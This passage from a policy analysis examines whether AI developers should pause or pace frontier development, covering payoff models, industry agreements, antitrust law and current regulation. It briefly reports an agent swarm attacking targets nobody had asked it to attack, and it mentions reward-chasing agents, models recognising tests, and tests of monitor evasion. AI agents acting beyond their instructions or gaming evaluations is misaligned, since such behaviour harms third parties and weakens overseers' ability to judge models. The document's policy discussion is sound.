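Companies have reasons to expect lasting damage from pausing. 80,000 Hours argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Anthropic made a similar point in a June 2026 blog post, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). In the example, a short pause would cost as much as an endless one only if the damage were severe. Even if the company lost half its income for good, its total loss would be 11, compared with 20 for an endless pause. But a company that was only a few months ahead could return as a follower, and it could not use those months again for a later pause, when its models might be more dangerous.

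Writers also disagree about whether stopped work would start again. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt to AI development would last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on rising investment, which depends on momentum, and that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest. Both are writing about AI development as a whole, but both arguments seem stronger for a single company. Its rivals would keep reminding it what the work was worth, and investors who lost patience with it could move their money to another company.

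A leading developer may be less exposed if its pursuers depend on it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about seven months behind American ones. It cites an estimate that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover about half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies held back new models for another six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

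This is evidence against the assumption that a six-month pause shortens a developer's lead by six months. But it concerns a slowdown by all the American companies together. If Anthropic paused alone, Chinese developers could keep learning from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's American rivals would still have their own computing power and research. A company would be least exposed if it were far ahead of followers that copy it, and no frontier developer is clearly in that position.

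### Why a conditional promise may be no easier to obtain

Irving argues that getting a company to promise to pause if others do is not strictly easier than getting it to pause alone. The conditional promise seems to ask less, since any company willing to stop alone would presumably also stop if others did. But Irving points out that it depends on evidence about rivals, and companies rarely act on evidence that ambiguous. To pause alone, a company needs to know only what its own teams are working on.

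Irving is right about the first step, but his plan mostly postpones the problem of telling whether rivals have joined the pause. The company must still decide that when the deadline comes. A rival might have stopped its largest training run but continued small experiments, or slowed down for unrelated reasons. Letting each company define its own pause makes this harder to judge. Under Irving's order, though, the company has already paused by the time it faces these questions, whereas under Anthropic's contingent commitments, a company that can't tell what its rivals are doing may never pause at all.

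Rivals also need to believe in the pause. In an older exchange about pausing AI, David Manheim wrote that a lone halt by a company or country is "not credible without assurances". Bensinger thought this too strong in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, and considered a voluntary, temporary moratorium clearly a good idea but not nearly enough. Credibility matters a great deal for Irving's purposes, because if rivals doubt the pause, the company gives up just as much and they have less reason to follow.

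Anthropic's delay of its next training run, announced at the end of November, resembles the first half of his plan. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and related teams, and was moving more than 100 others. It let smaller research continue, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the delay. A frontier developer can evidently define its own partial pause and reassign the people affected. But Anthropic tied the end of the delay to its own progress on security rather than to whether others joined, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a pause would draw them in.

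### Two replies to "Against SURA"

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander's essay that a mutual pause probably won't happen, and that if every careful company stopped, their chances in a continuing race would suffer. He disagrees about smaller steps. No one can order all the careful companies to stop at once, but a single researcher can resign or a single company can halt some of its work, and he thinks it far from obvious that either would hurt. He expects reasonable versions of these steps to help on balance even if no mutual pause follows, though he says it is unclear whether the net effect would be positive or negative.

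The choice between stopping and continuing could be close. In the invented figures from the discussion of "Against SURA", having careful companies in the lead added 10 points to the odds of a good outcome without a pause. On those figures, a resignation that raised the chance of a pause by one point would be justified only if it reduced that 10-point improvement by less than about 2 per cent. One researcher's departure may well do less damage than that, but a whole point is also a lot to expect from it. Mowshowitz also doubts, based on how the companies work now, that they would carry out a plan to make their most powerful systems safe. If he is right, their lead improves the odds by less, so less would be lost by stopping.

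Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the form of Alexander's reasoning. He compares it to a tweet by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds openly domineering. Alexander sounds much more thoughtful, but Buterin finds the same argument in both: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should accelerate and get there before the bad guys. Anyone in the race could make this argument, including those Alexander would want to stop.

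Buterin uses one of Alexander's own distinctions to argue against him. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander contrasted symmetric weapons such as violence, which work equally well for anyone, with asymmetric ones such as logical debate, which favour whoever is right. Getting ahead in AI is symmetric, since it works for anyone who manages it. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and a rule of racing whenever you trust yourself fails this test. In the payoff table, two developers that each follow this rule end up in mutual defection. Buterin claims only medium confidence in all of this.

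Buterin's objection shows that a company's confidence in its own motives is poor evidence that it is the safest developer, because its rivals have the same confidence. One developer may still be the safest, and the world may be better off if it wins. To identify that developer, an outsider would have to look at what each company spends on safety and what it gives up.

### The moral argument

Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He is not a deontologist, someone who judges acts by moral rules and not only by their results, but he thinks building such a thing is wrong by those rules. He accepts that someone might weigh the harms and benefits and build it anyway, as long as they don't pretend it is something else. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it if they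 didn't.

In its strict form, this argument rules out defection, however large the developer's exposure. It therefore conflicts with the last step of Irving's plan. If building a dangerous model is wrong whatever rivals do, it is still wrong three months later when none of them has paused. A company could avoid the conflict only if the pause had made its work safe enough.

Alexander answers, in a reply to Buterin that Pace quotes, that failing to reach a bargain does not oblige the better side to surrender. He opposes war but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, and he wants a world without nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to scrap its own while its enemies kept theirs. Pace offers a different comparison, in which Mexico's government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it and that a second group is arming to seize power first, arrest the cartels and restore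 democracy. Pace asks whether the government, having disrupted one militia, should reward the other or arrest it too.

Unlike Alexander's examples, Pace's version shows the supposedly better side creating the same kind of danger itself. But a government can arrest both militias, while an AI company that stops has no such power over its rivals. The comparison is therefore a better guide to how the public should treat the racing companies than to what one of those companies should do. Another of Pace's examples is closer to the choice facing staff. In it, an employee's safety-minded company starts building a doomsday device, arguing that its people are more upstanding than its competitor's.

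The moral argument applies most directly to people who believe the danger is real, so if they alone act on it, they leave the work to people who don't believe in the danger.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports his view that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic understood the risks but felt compelled to race because it believed someone less careful would otherwise get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that people should not settle in a company's internal chat.

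Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 per cent. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. Amodei and Coxon largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a company that sees it should keep building.

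Coxon is an imperfect example of the strict moral view, however, because he stopped alone to call for collective action. He was optimistic about coordination and thought agreements between American companies to slow down had become more feasible. According to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek report, he considered Anthropic sincere but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a joint slowdown.

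Coxon's resignation from Anthropic succeeded as publicity. paddo counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that well-known musicians were posting about it. But she also described a public already angry about data centres and alarmed by a July hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so it is hard to tell how much of the reaction was due to Coxon. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he gave up unvested stock options. His case does not show what a company would lose by stopping, because Anthropic lost only one pretraining researcher and kept going.

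### The "race to the top"

Amodei proposes a milder way of going first, which he calls a race to the top. A company adopts a responsible practice before its rivals do, stays at the frontier, and relies on recruits, customers and the press to push the others to copy it. In a November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that many candidates joined Anthropic because of some practice it was known for, and that he asks those who accept to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice.

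If he is right, recruits change both quantities. A researcher who chooses the careful company over the careless one raises *b* for the careful company and lowers *c* for the careless one. In the worked example, if *b* and *c* each change by more than 2, exposure and advantage both become negative and a self-interested rival adopts the practice. Once every company has adopted it, none gains recruits by having it, but a company that dropped it would lose some. A company could start this process with little risk and without any agreement.

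The argument that rivals will copy a developer's safety practices to attract recruits is most plausible for practices that are inexpensive and easy to notice. A long pause is expensive, and many researchers would not see it as a reason to join. Amodei's evidence is also his own recollection of what other companies became interested in. It doesn't show what they did or whether they were copying Anthropic. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practices they think it likes to hear about, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits want.

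His main objection is that Anthropic competes on capabilities as well as safety. He argues that by building more powerful models to stay influential, it spurs its rivals to do the same, and he considers even its best safety practices badly inadequate. Askell and colleagues expected competition to do more harm when the front-runners are close together, and another strong company at the front makes a close race more likely. The ChinaTalk estimates also suggest that when a careful leader releases a better model, it helps less careful developers catch up, because followers learn from the leader's models.

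Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first, and promises that Anthropic will stop if it can no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would recognise that point. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can race to the top from second place or from a tie for first, which weakens the case for staying in front. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead for safety and still attract the recruits and customers its influence depends on. Neither estimates how far behind Anthropic could fall before those recruits and customers went elsewhere.

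## The case for agreements among developers

Recruits and customers may push developers to copy one another's less demanding safety practices, but probably not a long pause. For more demanding measures, developers could agree beforehand on what each will do. An agreement can make each developer more confident in the others. It can also change the payoffs, so that developers lose less by being careful and gain less by cutting corners.

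### How an agreement changes the payoffs

Developers could share safety tools, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or software that monitors AI agents. If sharing saves a careful developer an amount *k*, whatever its rival does, then *a* and *b* both rise by *k*, so advantage and exposure both fall by *k*. In the worked example (*a* = 6, *b* = 0, *c* = 8, *d* = 2), advantage and exposure both start at 2, so a saving of more than 2 would remove the dilemma. But shared tools save only on the safety work itself, so if careful testing is expensive mainly because it means three months without sales, shared tests help only if they make the testing quicker.

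Developers could also agree to share gains, with whoever ends up ahead paying the other a share *t* of the gap between them. When one developer defects against a cooperator, the gap is 8, so the defector's payoff *c* falls to 8 − 8*t* and the cooperator's payoff *b* rises to 8*t*. When both behave alike, there is no gap and nobody pays. Advantage and exposure both become 2 − 8*t*, which is negative if *t* is more than a quarter. Nobody has to prove that the winner cut corners, because the payment depends only on results. But a developer that got ahead through better research would also have to pay.

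Outside inspection shortens the time in which a defection goes unseen. If a developer needs *L* quarters to notice that its rival has defected, and then defects as well, the two quantities over the whole game are

exposure = (*d* − *b*)(1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ)

advantage = [(*c* − *a*)(1 − δ^*L*) − (*a* − *d*)δ^*L*]/(1 − δ).

The table uses the same payoffs for developers in some hurry (δ = 0.7).

| Time to notice a defection | Exposure | Advantage | The developer cooperates |
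|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.0 | −7.3 | if *p* > 21% |
| Two quarters | 3.4 | −3.1 | if *p* > 52% |
| Four quarters | 5.1 | 1.9 | never |

If detection takes a year, a defector gains more during that year than it loses afterwards. Faster inspection can therefore make cooperation possible without any fine, provided rivals respond to what the inspectors find.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

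The best-known plan for such an agreement appeared in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

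His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

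Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a coordinated slowdown could provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". On this view, a developer that slows down would not fall behind if its competitors slowed down too.

The heads of three rival developers endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for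 the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the appeal was a bid for favourable regulation. The endorsements may have raised each company's estimate of *p*, but they did not change the payoffs.

A written agreement followed on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of oversight and relies on the industry to regulate itself. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks its reputation but not a fine.

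By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more than voluntary coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and called it an experiment, according to Tech Trenches. So the company would accept a delay four to six times as long if its American rivals had to accept it too. Part of that difference may reflect caution about an untested rule, but it is also a rough measure of how much exposure limits what a company will do alone.

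An agreement among some developers leaves its members exposed to developers outside it. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She infers from American policy that the implicit answer is the larger the better. If no lead counts as large enough, democracies will never have room to slow down.

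Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei's first essay ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on self-improvement harder still, and a full pause hardest. The ranking roughly follows exposure, meaning how much a country would lose if the other side cheated. A country would lose little by banning a use it does not want, but could lose its lead by pausing alone.

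### Limits measured by perplexity

Developers that agree to slow down need a way to tell how far each has advanced. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and is lower for better models. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely pieces of text, and a score of 0.76 reduces that number to 2.1.

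Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to not crossing a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One candidate milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and perplexity, alongside other evaluations, would define the thresholds. They argued for shared standards by pointing to OpenAI's own exposure. It had paused its most capable models in September at "a real competitive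 cost", without knowing whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. But as Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out, the proposal includes no number, deadline or referee.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code or solve scientific problems. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

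| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Mowshowitz also notes, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that by this measure OpenAI made little progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the improvement came after pretraining.

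If developers can meet a limit without slowing down, the advantage from defecting remains. Let *g* be the cost of gaming the measure, for instance by getting the same capability through reinforcement learning. A developer that does this against a careful rival gets *c* − *g* and avoids the penalty because it has formally complied. Its advantage is *c* − *g* − *a*, regardless of the fine for crossing the limit. In the worked example this is 2 − *g*, so a developer with *g* = 0.5 still gains 1.5. Its rival sees a compliant score and does not retaliate, so repeated dealings don't discourage gaming either.

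Gaming could also make models more dangerous. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores. In Anthropic's recent automated tests, models with more pretraining behaved better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for the smaller Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes such scores harder to interpret. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the time at the limit to find better ways to train and be ready to leap ahead once it rose.

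Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity misses gains outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies because they use different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also says the scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict the company's internal code, which no rival could use as a test.

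Kaplan would combine several checks: capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded auditors, and a wait before a developer uses a new model to build its successor. OpenAI also wants evaluations besides perplexity, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. With several checks, *g* becomes the resources needed to get round all of them at once, but there is also more room for argument about whether someone has crossed the line.

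### Older promises

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A careful leading developer that believed this could use its lead to work on safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and the charter left the specifics to later agreements. The company does not appear to have withdrawn the promise or acted on it. Its November proposal does not mention the promise, and favours a market in which many companies succeed over a race with a single winner.

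In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a pledge to give away part of any extreme profits. Under their illustrative scale, a company would give away nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything beyond. With world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company that made $2.4 trillion in a year would owe about $250 billion and keep about nine tenths of its profits.

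This would do little to slow a race. The money goes to the public rather than to the careful rival, so *b* stays the same, and a careful winner pays as much as a careless one. The clause is better suited to its main purpose of spreading the benefits of AI. No frontier developer appears to have signed one. OpenAI once had something similar, a cap on investors' returns with the excess going to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

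Developers have made more progress on sharing information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and the arrangement appears to still be in place. OpenAI later called for developers to share safety research and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics" as well (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). Developers that receive a warning about a newly found flaw don't have to find it themselves, but they can't learn from the warning how thoroughly the sender tests its own models.

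### What competition law allows

The agreements that would most reduce the advantage of defecting are also the most likely to be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

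The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, since there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. A version in which each company signs a separate contract with a common auditor is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product. The commitments, verification and consequences for defecting that make a pause work are also good evidence of an unlawful agreement.

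Courts may not accept safety as a defense either. The Supreme Court rejected it when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. AI may differ, since much of the danger falls on people who never bought the product, but a company relying on that argument would risk years of litigation and triple damages. Infobae reports that six days after the September endorsements, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to a slowdown that would hold back their products.

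European law gives companies more grounds to defend such agreements. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that limit technical development, but it exempts those that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and preserve competition. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreement on minimum safety testing resembles the washing-machine agreement. A ceiling on capability looks more like the carmakers' agreement, although it would be meant to reduce harm, while theirs left avoidable pollution in place.

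Companies can therefore probably share test methods and reports of flaws on both sides of the Atlantic, as long as they don't exchange prices or release plans. Each can also admit evaluators on its own. A binding pause or a common speed limit probably needs help from governments, which is why Amodei wants the US government to grant antitrust waivers. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before addressing safety. He is right about monitoring and testing, which a company can do alone. The common limits that he and Brockman proposed in November are harder to distinguish from an agreement, even if each company formally adopts them on its own.

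### Two industries that regulated themselves

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects and rates plants, and tells the chief executives of the other operators how each one did. By the industry's own count, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. This decline cannot all be credited to INPO, because every operator belonged to it, which leaves no outsiders for comparison, and the government regulator was also becoming stricter.

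The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, offers a better test because many companies stayed out. American manufacturers adopted it in 1988, four years after the Bhopal disaster in India. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members reduced their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies, and by some measures more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they found that membership cut accidents by more than half.

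These results are consistent if companies keep the promises they have their own reasons to keep. A company has good reason to prevent explosions, which wreck its own plant, but less reason to prevent pollution, because much of the harm falls on its neighbours. If AI companies behave the same way, a pact without sanctions would do more to make them protect their models from theft than to make them run expensive tests that mainly protect the public.

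Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO did better because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, could monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. The operators also had less to gain by cheating. Most sold electricity in their own territories, so neglecting safety won them few customers from one another, and another serious accident could have turned the public against them all. AI developers may also fear a backlash against the whole industry, but they compete for the same customers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a failure of self-regulation under such competition, saying that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

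Inspectors need independence as well as access. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's comparison of evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He expects evaluators who are paid much less than the Anthropic staff they work beside to end up applying for jobs there. Mowshowitz adds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If companies can limit inspections at will, inspections may shorten the detection time much less than the table assumes.

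### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

An agreement that preserves developers' relative positions also keeps the leaders ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit Anthropic and other established companies because only they could afford the new requirements. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks the proposals all help a company already winning the race. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". A joint slowdown might also relieve financial pressure. Infobae, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's revenue had levelled off at a rate of about $50 billion a year, while four of its computing contracts total about $710 billion over several years.

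The suspicion is reasonable, but a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. Felstead thinks distrust of agreements between competitors is well founded, and wants a narrow exception for safety, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei himself warned that letting the big technology companies regulate themselves is not enough on its own. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, a change that a cartel would normally welcome.

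How far a slowdown protects the leaders depends on whether it limits the speed of improvement or the level of capability. If an agreement caps how fast every developer may improve, the gaps between them stay roughly as they were. A ceiling on capability, such as the one Pachocki proposes, stops the leaders first, while followers can carry on until they reach it. A developer six months ahead that waits at the ceiling for six months could lose its whole lead. Start-ups far below the ceiling would not need to pay for evaluators or lengthy safety reports if those duties applied only near it. A ceiling is therefore less open than a speed limit to the charge of creating a cartel, but it also gives the leaders less reason to sign.

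## The case for binding rules, and the case against them

A developer can refuse to sign an agreement with its rivals, or sign it and leave later, but it can escape a law only by moving abroad or giving up the market. Supporters of binding rules argue that a law can therefore penalize defection in a way that promises can't, and that a developer whose rivals face the same penalty has less reason to expect that it will be careful alone. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. A law could give both companies that assurance.

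Developers that shared safety tools or gains by contract would lower both exposure and advantage, so some supporters of binding rules overstate their case when they claim that only law can do this. But the developer most inclined to cut corners has the most reason not to sign such a contract.

### What each instrument changes

A required level of safety changes the payoffs only through the penalty for breaching it. A fine on every defection lowers advantage and exposure equally, and in the worked example (*a* = 6, *b* = 0, *c* = 8, *d* = 2) an expected fine above 2 is enough if developers pay at once. But investigations and appeals take time. If each quarter counts for seven tenths as much as the one before (δ = 0.7), a fine due in two years counts for only 0.7^8, or about 6 per cent, of its face value, so the fine would have to be about 35 to outweigh a gain of 2. At δ = 0.9, a fine of 5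 would be enough. A developer that expects the next model to settle the contest can plan to pay the fine out of its winnings. An order to stop work is more effective against such a developer because it takes away the lead.

Liability for harm works like a fine that a developer pays only if something goes wrong. Spending less on safety makes a disaster more likely, which raises the damages the developer can expect to pay and so lowers both *c* and *d*. Nobody has to decide in advance which tests matter. But a company can't pay more than it owns, a limit economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose spending less on safety saves a company $20 billion and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The added expected harm is $100 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $10 billion, which is less than it saves.

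Victims must also show who harmed them. If someone builds a weapon with advice from three companies' models, the victims may be unable to prove that any one model made the difference. This is most likely when every developer is careless, because then there are several plausible culprits. Liability may therefore lower *c*, the payoff from being careless alone, by more than it lowers *d*, the payoff when every developer is careless, and so reduce advantage more than exposure. A negligence rule has the same effect if judges base their standard of reasonable care on what the industry usually does. American courts, however, treat custom as evidence, not as a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few of their competitors supplied them.

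Compulsory insurance replaces a distant, uncertain loss with a yearly premium. If insurers charge careless developers more, this lowers *c* and *d* straight away, and victims have someone to collect from. However, insurers would have to price disasters that have never happened, and they don't offer unlimited cover. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of cover per site, and if an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays into a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. The pool gives operators a reason to watch one another, but the full $16 billion would cover less than 0.2 per cent of the $10 trillion disaster above.

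A duty to disclose changes none of the four payoffs unless customers or investors act on the information. Like outside inspection, it mainly helps rivals notice a defection sooner. Disclosure can also backfire by revealing that a rival is careless.

Public money for safety work raises *a* and *b*, as shared safety tools do, so a large enough grant would remove the dilemma. Grants don't require the government to catch defectors, and they work even on a company too poor to pay damages. But a grant that also covered the delay would pay some of the world's most valuable companies for postponed sales. Free computing time and government testing teams, which speed up the tests, are easier to defend.

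Penalties work badly against a developer outside the jurisdiction. Suppose the law fines one developer 3 for defecting, while its foreign rival keeps defecting without penalty. For the developer at home, *d* falls from 2 to −1 and *b* stays at 0, so its exposure by the formula is now negative and it obeys. But the fine doesn't raise the payoff from cooperating alone, so the developer gets 0 where it got 2 before the law. Opponents of regulation have this loss in mind when they bring up China.

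### The rules as they stand

The table sets out the main laws and bills as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
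| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a framework; pass it to auditors and, for the largest developers, licensed verifiers | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Bill in a House committee |
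| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Build no superintelligence; pause advanced development until a regulator has rules | Closure of the company; 20 years in prison for individuals | Bill, not passed |

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. Each company writes its own framework for catastrophic risks, with no required level of safety, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. Rivals can therefore trust a published promise more than when only the company's reputation backed it. But a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising little, so the law encourages vague frameworks. A company can also weaken its framework later if it publishes its reasons.

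The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was much stronger than the final version. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law. The amended version drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

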